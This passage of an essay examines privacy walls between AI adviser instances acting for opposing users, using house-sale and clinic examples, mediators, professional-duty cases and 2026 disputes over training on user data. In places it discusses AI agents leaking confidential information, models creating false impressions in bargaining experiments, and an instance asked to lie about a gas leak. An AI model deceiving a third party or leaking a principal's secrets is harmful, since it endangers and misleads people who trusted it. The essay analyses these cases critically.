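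The size of the gain from pooling matters more than either adjustment. In the invented table for the clinic, the walls scored 6 and pooling 9, so $v$ is 6 and $g$ is 3. The walls are therefore better only if pooling would stop more than a third of candid patients from speaking openly. That could happen with some illnesses, but the wall is clearly harder to justify for Dora's appointment than for Ben's price.

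### A mediator that keeps both secrets

A critic can object that the company has an option besides a wall and full pooling, because impartiality requires only that it use private information, while privacy restricts disclosing it. Without showing Ana's instance the figure £320,000, the company could give both limits to a sealed mediator, a separate program that compares them, tells Ana and Ben only that a deal is possible, and then deletes what it read. Ana and Ben would know that it was worth continuing to talk without learning each other's limits.

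This is probably the strongest objection to the privacy argument. In the house-sale figures, the whole £1,000 gain from pooling comes from sales that would otherwise have fallen through, and a simple "yes" might rescue many of them. A cryptographic technique called secure multi-party computation also lets people compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another, so the two sides might not even have to trust the company to keep their figures secret.

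The distinction between use and disclosure already appears in research on AI agents. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) allow an agent to use everything its principal tells it but not to disclose facts that an opponent could exploit. They measure leakage by having a second model try to reconstruct those facts from the agent's replies. The small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct leaked about 37% of the exploitable information, weighted by seriousness. Special training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. But their work also shows the first difficulty for the mediator, that people can often infer a secret from how someone uses it.

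Suppose the mediator recommends splitting the difference, at £310,000. Ana's minimum is £300,000, so she can double the recommended price, subtract her minimum, and learn that Ben's limit is exactly £320,000. If the mediator had picked a price at random between the two limits, say £307,000, she would have learned little more than that Ben could pay at least that much.

A mediator that answers only yes or no reveals less, provided nobody can keep asking. Suppose Ana believes that Ben's limit is between £300,000 and £340,000. By entering a false minimum of £320,000 and seeing whether a deal exists, she learns which half of that range his limit is in. Each further attempt halves the range again, so after six attempts she would know his limit to within £1,000. To prevent this, the company would have to allow each side only one entry per sale and stop them from opening new accounts to get another.

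The mediator also can't count on honest figures. If it splits the difference, Ana can raise the recommended price to £313,000 by claiming that her minimum is £306,000. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side is sure a deal is possible, no scheme can make honesty the best policy for both sides, complete every worthwhile sale, leave both willing to take part and run without outside money. A mediator could still do better than a wall, but it would probably not capture the full £1,000.

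The second difficulty would remain even if nothing leaked. If a sealed mediator compared Carl's rash with Dora's cough and gave Dora the appointment, neither would learn anything about the other. But Carl described his rash to get help, and the company would have used the description to put him behind Dora. He could reasonably say he would have done better to keep quiet. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that an AI adviser should have a duty not to share or sell what users tell it, or otherwise use it in ways that harm them. On that view, using a confidence against the person who shared it is a betrayal even if nobody else hears it. Mondaq drew the same conclusion about the English solicitors and the £1 search.

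This second reply is persuasive only where the person spoke in confidence to his own adviser. An emergency nurse also uses what patients tell her to decide who waits. A patient with a sprained ankle knows why she is asking, so he has no grounds for feeling betrayed when she takes someone with chest pains first. Carl's complaint depends on the terms under which he described his rash, and the company could offer different terms.

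### If both sides agree to a mediator

Suppose the company offers the mediator as an option. Ana gets a code from her instance and sends it to Ben, and the mediator opens only if he enters it. The company therefore doesn't have to search conversations to find out who is dealing with whom. If they both accept, using their figures no longer breaks a confidence, because their agreement changes what Nissenbaum's theory calls the transmission principle. Consent was also among the few things that made the people Tran and colleagues surveyed more comfortable with sharing.

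The disclosure formula also mostly doesn't apply to an optional mediator. Compulsory pooling leads some people to stop talking, but anyone who dislikes an optional mediator can decline it and keep the walled help, worth £9,000. On these figures, a wall with an optional mediator does at least as well as a wall alone, and does better whenever both sides accept the mediator and it saves a sale that would otherwise fail.

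So if Ana and Ben agree to a mediator, their privacy is no longer a reason for the company to refuse them one. The company may have other reasons, such as cost or the difficulty of building the mediator securely. The wall would remain for people who decline and for everything Ana and Ben didn't agree to share. Their instances could also stay partial. Once Ana knows that a deal is possible, her instance can still advise her to hold out for £315,000.

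Consent has weak points. If most serious buyers accept the mediator, Ana may treat a wish for privacy as an admission and suspect anyone who declines, and Ben may accept only to avoid looking evasive. There is less pressure when few people use the mediator, but then it helps fewer people.

It also matters when the company asks for consent, particularly in the clinic. Once Carl knows that he has a rash and that someone sicker might want the appointment, he has good reason to refuse. If only patients with serious symptoms accept, the mediator has nobody with milder symptoms to rank them against. The company would do better to ask people when they open their accounts, when, like the choosers behind the veil, they don't yet know whether they will be in Carl's position or Dora's. Many might still refuse. Tran and colleagues found that users were on average unwilling to let a chatbot see their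 emails or search history, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month.

### Can a company profit from the walls?

Confidentiality is good for business. Aguirre and colleagues recommend loyal AI assistants partly because loyalty would be a significant marketing advantage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Robbins suspects that such a privilege would mainly shield the companies from scrutiny.

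A commercial motive doesn't by itself undermine the justification. Banks install vaults partly because nobody would deposit money without them, and the vaults still protect the money. Likewise, if an AI company keeps Ben's secrets because it would otherwise lose him as a customer, he still gets the privacy he wanted. But a company could also profit from the walls because customers like an adviser who fights for them, and because it can plead ignorance when other people complain. A company that built its walls only for those reasons would fail the test of independence.

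Outsiders can judge the executives' motives by whether the company respects privacy when doing so costs it money. If it tells Ana and Ben that their conversations are too private to share with a mediator they both want, but uses the same conversations to choose advertisements, it is hard to believe that privacy is its reason for refusing. Similarly, Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* explains that the judge found Heppner could not expect confidentiality partly because the provider's privacy policy allowed the company to train on what users wrote and to disclose it to third parties.

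Such a policy weakens the argument from trust. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because the conversations felt private, and one said that this "definitely reduces a barrier for me being candid". The study calls that sense of privacy illusory, since courts can demand the conversations and companies can often train on them. Still, the policy doesn't prove that the wall between users is a pretense. Ben has far more to fear from Ana's instance than from a training process that filters out his name, so a company might sensibly protect him from her instance while permitting the training.

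If people speak freely only because they misunderstand what happens to their words, the company can't take credit for making it safe to do so. To use the disclosure formula fairly, the company would have to measure $p$ among users who know what the wall does and doesn't keep out.

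## What the walls do not excuse

Suppose the company built its walls to protect people's privacy, would keep them even if they excused nothing, and tells users plainly how they work. Ana's instance may then push for a high price without knowing what Ben can afford. But the walls don't excuse it for ignoring harm it can see in its own conversation.

### Harm in plain view

Suppose Ana mentions to her instance that an engineer has found her boiler leaking carbon monoxide. Rather than pay £200 for a repair, she asks the instance to tell Ben that the heating is in good order. The wall keeps the instance from knowing Ben's finances, but it still knows that the leak endangers anyone who sleeps in the house.

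Giving Ana's interests more weight doesn't mean giving other people's interests none. Suppose the leak has a 1 in 500 chance of killing somebody, and preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use when they plan roads. The expected harm is then £4,000. An instance that counted harm to outsiders at a tenth of its size would still put it at £400, twice the £200 cost of the repair. Leaving the boiler alone would look better only if the instance counted Ana's interests more than twenty times as heavily as Ben's.

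Most people would object to the lie regardless of how its benefits and harms added up. Ana has no right to deceive Ben about a carbon monoxide leak, so she can't give her adviser that right. The same limit would apply to an adviser who knew everything about Ben.

The wall also hides particular facts better than general ones. Carl's instance didn't know about Dora when it took the clinic's last appointment, but it could guess that other patients wanted the appointment and that some were sicker than a man with a rash. Suppose that waiting a week would lower Carl's well-being by 1 unit, but would give the slot a 10% chance of going to someone who would otherwise lose 30 units. The expected benefit to others is then 3 units. An instance that counted Carl's interests double would weigh his loss at 2 units, so it would still have reason to ask him whether the rash could wait.

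The AI should ask Carl rather than give the slot away, because he may know something that makes his case urgent. If the clinic's other callers mostly have colds, the 10% is far too high and Carl may as well book. Still, the fact that the AI didn't know about Dora is a weaker defense than it first seemed.

### What the developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to think and behave, addresses Ben's position almost directly. It asks Claude to keep caring about people in a conversation who are not its principals. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party but not represent that party's interests. Anthropic also wants Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. So Ana's instance could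 argue for £318,000 but could not lie about the boiler.

Anthropic's standard of honesty also rules out creating false impressions with technically true statements. Bargaining experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed that models don't reliably meet this standard. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may fall short of what the constitution describes.

OpenAI gives its models a narrower job. Outsiders do count, since one goal of its *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent "serious harm to users or others". But *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people dislike the result. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based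 on OpenAI's view of the social good, it would be deciding moral questions for a great many people.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

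Both companies would presumably want their models to refuse Ana's request about the boiler. They may differ more over smaller harms. Suppose she asks for an email that hurries Ben into signing before his survey comes back. Signing early could cost him thousands of pounds, but that isn't obviously "serious harm". Anthropic prefers judgment to strict rules, so Claude has some room to suggest a fairer email. A model that follows OpenAI's chain of command has more reason to write the email Ana wants, as long as it contains nothing false.

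OpenAI's division of labor resembles that between Goodin's lifeguard and the town. This arrangement is reasonable, but it leaves the company responsible for checking that its obedient models benefit, on the whole, people who never instructed them.

### When Ben has no adviser

So far Ben has had an instance as capable as Ana's. Suppose instead that he has never used an AI model and writes his own emails. Goodin's coverage condition, that everyone should have a protector, then no longer holds. A residual duty is one still owed to people outside an assignment, above all to those who, like Ben in this case, have no assigned protector.

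This doesn't mean Ana's instance should become neutral. She would lose its support because Ben has no adviser, and she could fairly ask why she should. Lawyers regularly face this problem. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which most American states have adopted in some form, a lawyer may negotiate with someone who has no lawyer, but she must not let him think she is disinterested, and she must correct him if he seems to misunderstand her role. If his interests may conflict with her client's, the only legal advice she may give him is to get a lawyer.

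Under these rules, emails from Ana's instance would have to say that an AI adviser wrote them for the seller, and perhaps that Ben might want his own advice. Otherwise, he might take a fluent, friendly message about a "fair market price" as neutral information.

Anthropic's constitution is stricter than the lawyers' rules on one point. Under the bar association's commentary, a negotiator's claim about what her client will accept ordinarily doesn't count as a statement of fact, so Ana's lawyer could say that Ana won't go below £318,000 when the true figure is £300,000. An instance that follows the constitution could refuse to discuss Ana's minimum but could not make up a false one.

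Suppose Ben also writes that he must sign by Friday or lose his right to buy, and Ana's instance knows there is no such deadline. An adviser on Ben's side would have quickly corrected him, but he has none, so Ana's instance should correct the mistake, or at least not base its strategy on it. Ana loses only an advantage she had no claim to, and her instance can still bargain hard over the price.

How much more Ben is owed depends on why he has no adviser. If he dislikes chatbots and enjoys haggling, he has chosen his position. If he reads English poorly and can't afford a solicitor, he is like Goodin's patient who was on no doctor's list, so all the doctors had to look after him. The duty to Ben likewise doesn't fall on Ana's instance alone. The company could meet much of it by offering him a free instance, though it would then be acting for both sides and would need both to consent. It could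 avoid that difficulty by pointing him to a housing charity or a competitor's model.

### Danger to life

Advocates have sometimes kept silent about facts much more serious than a price. After a car accident in Minnesota in 1956, the defendants' doctor examined an injured passenger, David Spaulding, and found an aortic aneurysm that could have killed him and that his own doctors had missed. The defense lawyers said nothing and settled the claim for $6,500. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), the Minnesota Supreme Court let him reopen the settlement, largely because he had been a minor when a court approved it, but it did not hold that the lawyers had a duty to tell him. Today's *Model Rules* would at least permit a lawyer to tell him, since they allow disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

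Therapists can have a stronger duty. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. He seemed rational and promised to stay away from her, so they let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her.

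Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person, for example by giving a warning or calling the police. Justice Tobriner wrote for the majority, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Justice Clark, dissenting, feared that dangerous patients would stop confiding in therapists or avoid treatment, and that more people would die.

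Some evidence supports Clark's fear. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5%. The states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is still a reason to prefer a narrow duty to report threats over a broad one.

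An AI company is not a therapist, and an instance usually can't phone anyone. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting its principals' wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, because it doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet. That is sensible, but it means any duty to protect a threatened person falls on the company's staff.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. It said it was not then reporting people at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

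A case from British Columbia tested this kind of threshold. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar over violent content. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that employees had debated whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the account didn't show a credible and imminent plan and made no report. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school. OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones, which don't require a user to have revealed a target, a method and a time.

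OpenAI's staff had read the material, so no wall between users kept them ignorant here. They had to decide whether it was alarming enough. That decision is harder than it looks afterwards, because so few of the people who write violent things go on to kill. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning a murder. Software that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the other users would flag about 100,000 harmless people, so fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged users would be planning a murder.

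These odds are a good reason not to send every flagged conversation to the police. They are a much weaker reason for silence once a person has read a particular conversation and been worried enough to argue about it with colleagues. At that stage, confidentiality has to be weighed against the possibility that somebody will die.

### What the designers owe after launch

OpenAI changed its threshold for reporting after people had died. Designers can often look for trouble earlier, and no one else can do it for them, because an instance can't see past its wall.

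Simulated contests for clinic appointments would help, but a clean result would prove less than it seems to. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the right patient got the appointment in all 3,000 simulated contests, the company could be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 1 in 1,000. If its instances make a million bookings a year, as many as 1,000 patients could still lose out. The company would have to keep checking for harm after launch and give outsiders a way to complain, because a patient who phoned the clinic and lost her place to an AI has no account through which to report it.

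If the review does find a problem, the company could relax the wall without removing it. For example, an instance could, with the patient's permission, send the clinic one word, "urgent" or "routine", and leave the clinic to rank the requests. No patient's symptoms would reach another patient's instance, and the receptionist could use the same labels to rank people who telephone. Some patients would exaggerate, but they already do that on the phone.

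The duty to redraw a wall becomes stronger as evidence of harm accumulates. On the first day, a designer can say that nobody had thought of patients like Dora. After a year of complaints, the designer is knowingly keeping a system that hurts them, and has to show that it does enough good to justify the harm.

### Could anyone check?

When firms rely on an internal barrier in court, English judges expect them to prove that it works, but AI companies have so far mostly asked the public to trust that their barriers work. Two disputes in September 2026 show how little an outsider can confirm. In both, the company that ran the barrier was the user's rival.

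On September 23 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre objected that he and colleagues in Copenhagen had studied the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their results, but had shared some with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers.

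Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story republished by The Irish Times. He didn't allege deliberate copying. Hunt (2026) reports for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

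Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Its defense therefore relies on users' conversations being kept separate from both Claude's training and the company's own biologists.

Outsiders can read Anthropic's technical report on the discovery. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) summarizes the report, which describes 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours and a first phase that ran "without human intervention". These details describe the search, but Mestre is worried about what the model had learned before the search began. Anthropic's consumer terms let it train on conversations when users agree, so outsiders would want to know exactly which models and period its denial covers.

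The resemblance between the two findings is weak evidence of a leak. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems." Claude could have reached the same finding from published data, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

The other dispute began on September 8, when OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been using smooth forces in their work on the related Euler equations, and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* that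 he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone, but he wants an independent investigation.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither the company's researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, and that "no specific user data was accessed" to solve the problem. The company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

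The two months include the pair's breakthrough on August 15, the most important part of the complaint. But the pair had worked on the problem for almost a year, as Willison (2026) notes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, and the stronger denial doesn't cover their earlier drafts.

Removing names also protects a mathematician much less than it protects Ben. Ben's £320,000 limit is useless to Ana unless she knows it is his, but a promising approach to a famous problem is just as valuable without a name attached.

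Outsiders could verify the proof because OpenAI released a version that a computer can check. OpenAI also offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used. The prompts would help show whether anyone had steered the agents toward the pair's method, but not what the model had learned in training. It is also unclear from the public record whether OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on the drafts. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on data from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default, and Live Science could not establish which kind Buckmaster had.

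The proofs themselves don't settle it either. OpenAI points out that its Euler result concerns a fluid with no outside force, whereas the pair's result has one. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Euler proof used a different method from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. OpenAI's explanation is that it gave separate groups of agents every official version of the problem, including those with a force.

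Some information also reached OpenAI through rumors, which no software could have blocked. The company says it started work on September 1 after hearing that someone had solved two great problems, and it later realized that the rumors related to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Such rumors could have spread among mathematicians even if the wall around the pair's Codex sessions held perfectly.

There are ways to test a wall like this. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted random numbers in a model's training text and then ranked every possible number by how probable the trained model made it. They defined a planted number's exposure as

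$$\log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank}),$$

where $|R|$ is how many numbers were possible. A nine-digit number that ranks first out of a billion has an exposure of about 30, while one the model never saw would typically score about 1. Mestre or Buckmaster could have hidden such a number in a draft, though the company or an auditor would probably have to do the ranking, since the public can't usually see a model's probabilities. A high score would be strong evidence that the company had trained on the draft. A low one would prove little, because a filter might remove an odd number and leave the scientific idea beside it.

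An outside auditor could do better by examining the training records directly, without publishing anyone's conversations, but she would have to be free to report what she found. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what outside evaluators published about the safety of their models, and that OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Some such cuts would be legitimate here too, since the records contain other people's secrets. But if the company could also cut the auditor's conclusions, Mestre and Buckmaster would again have to take its word.
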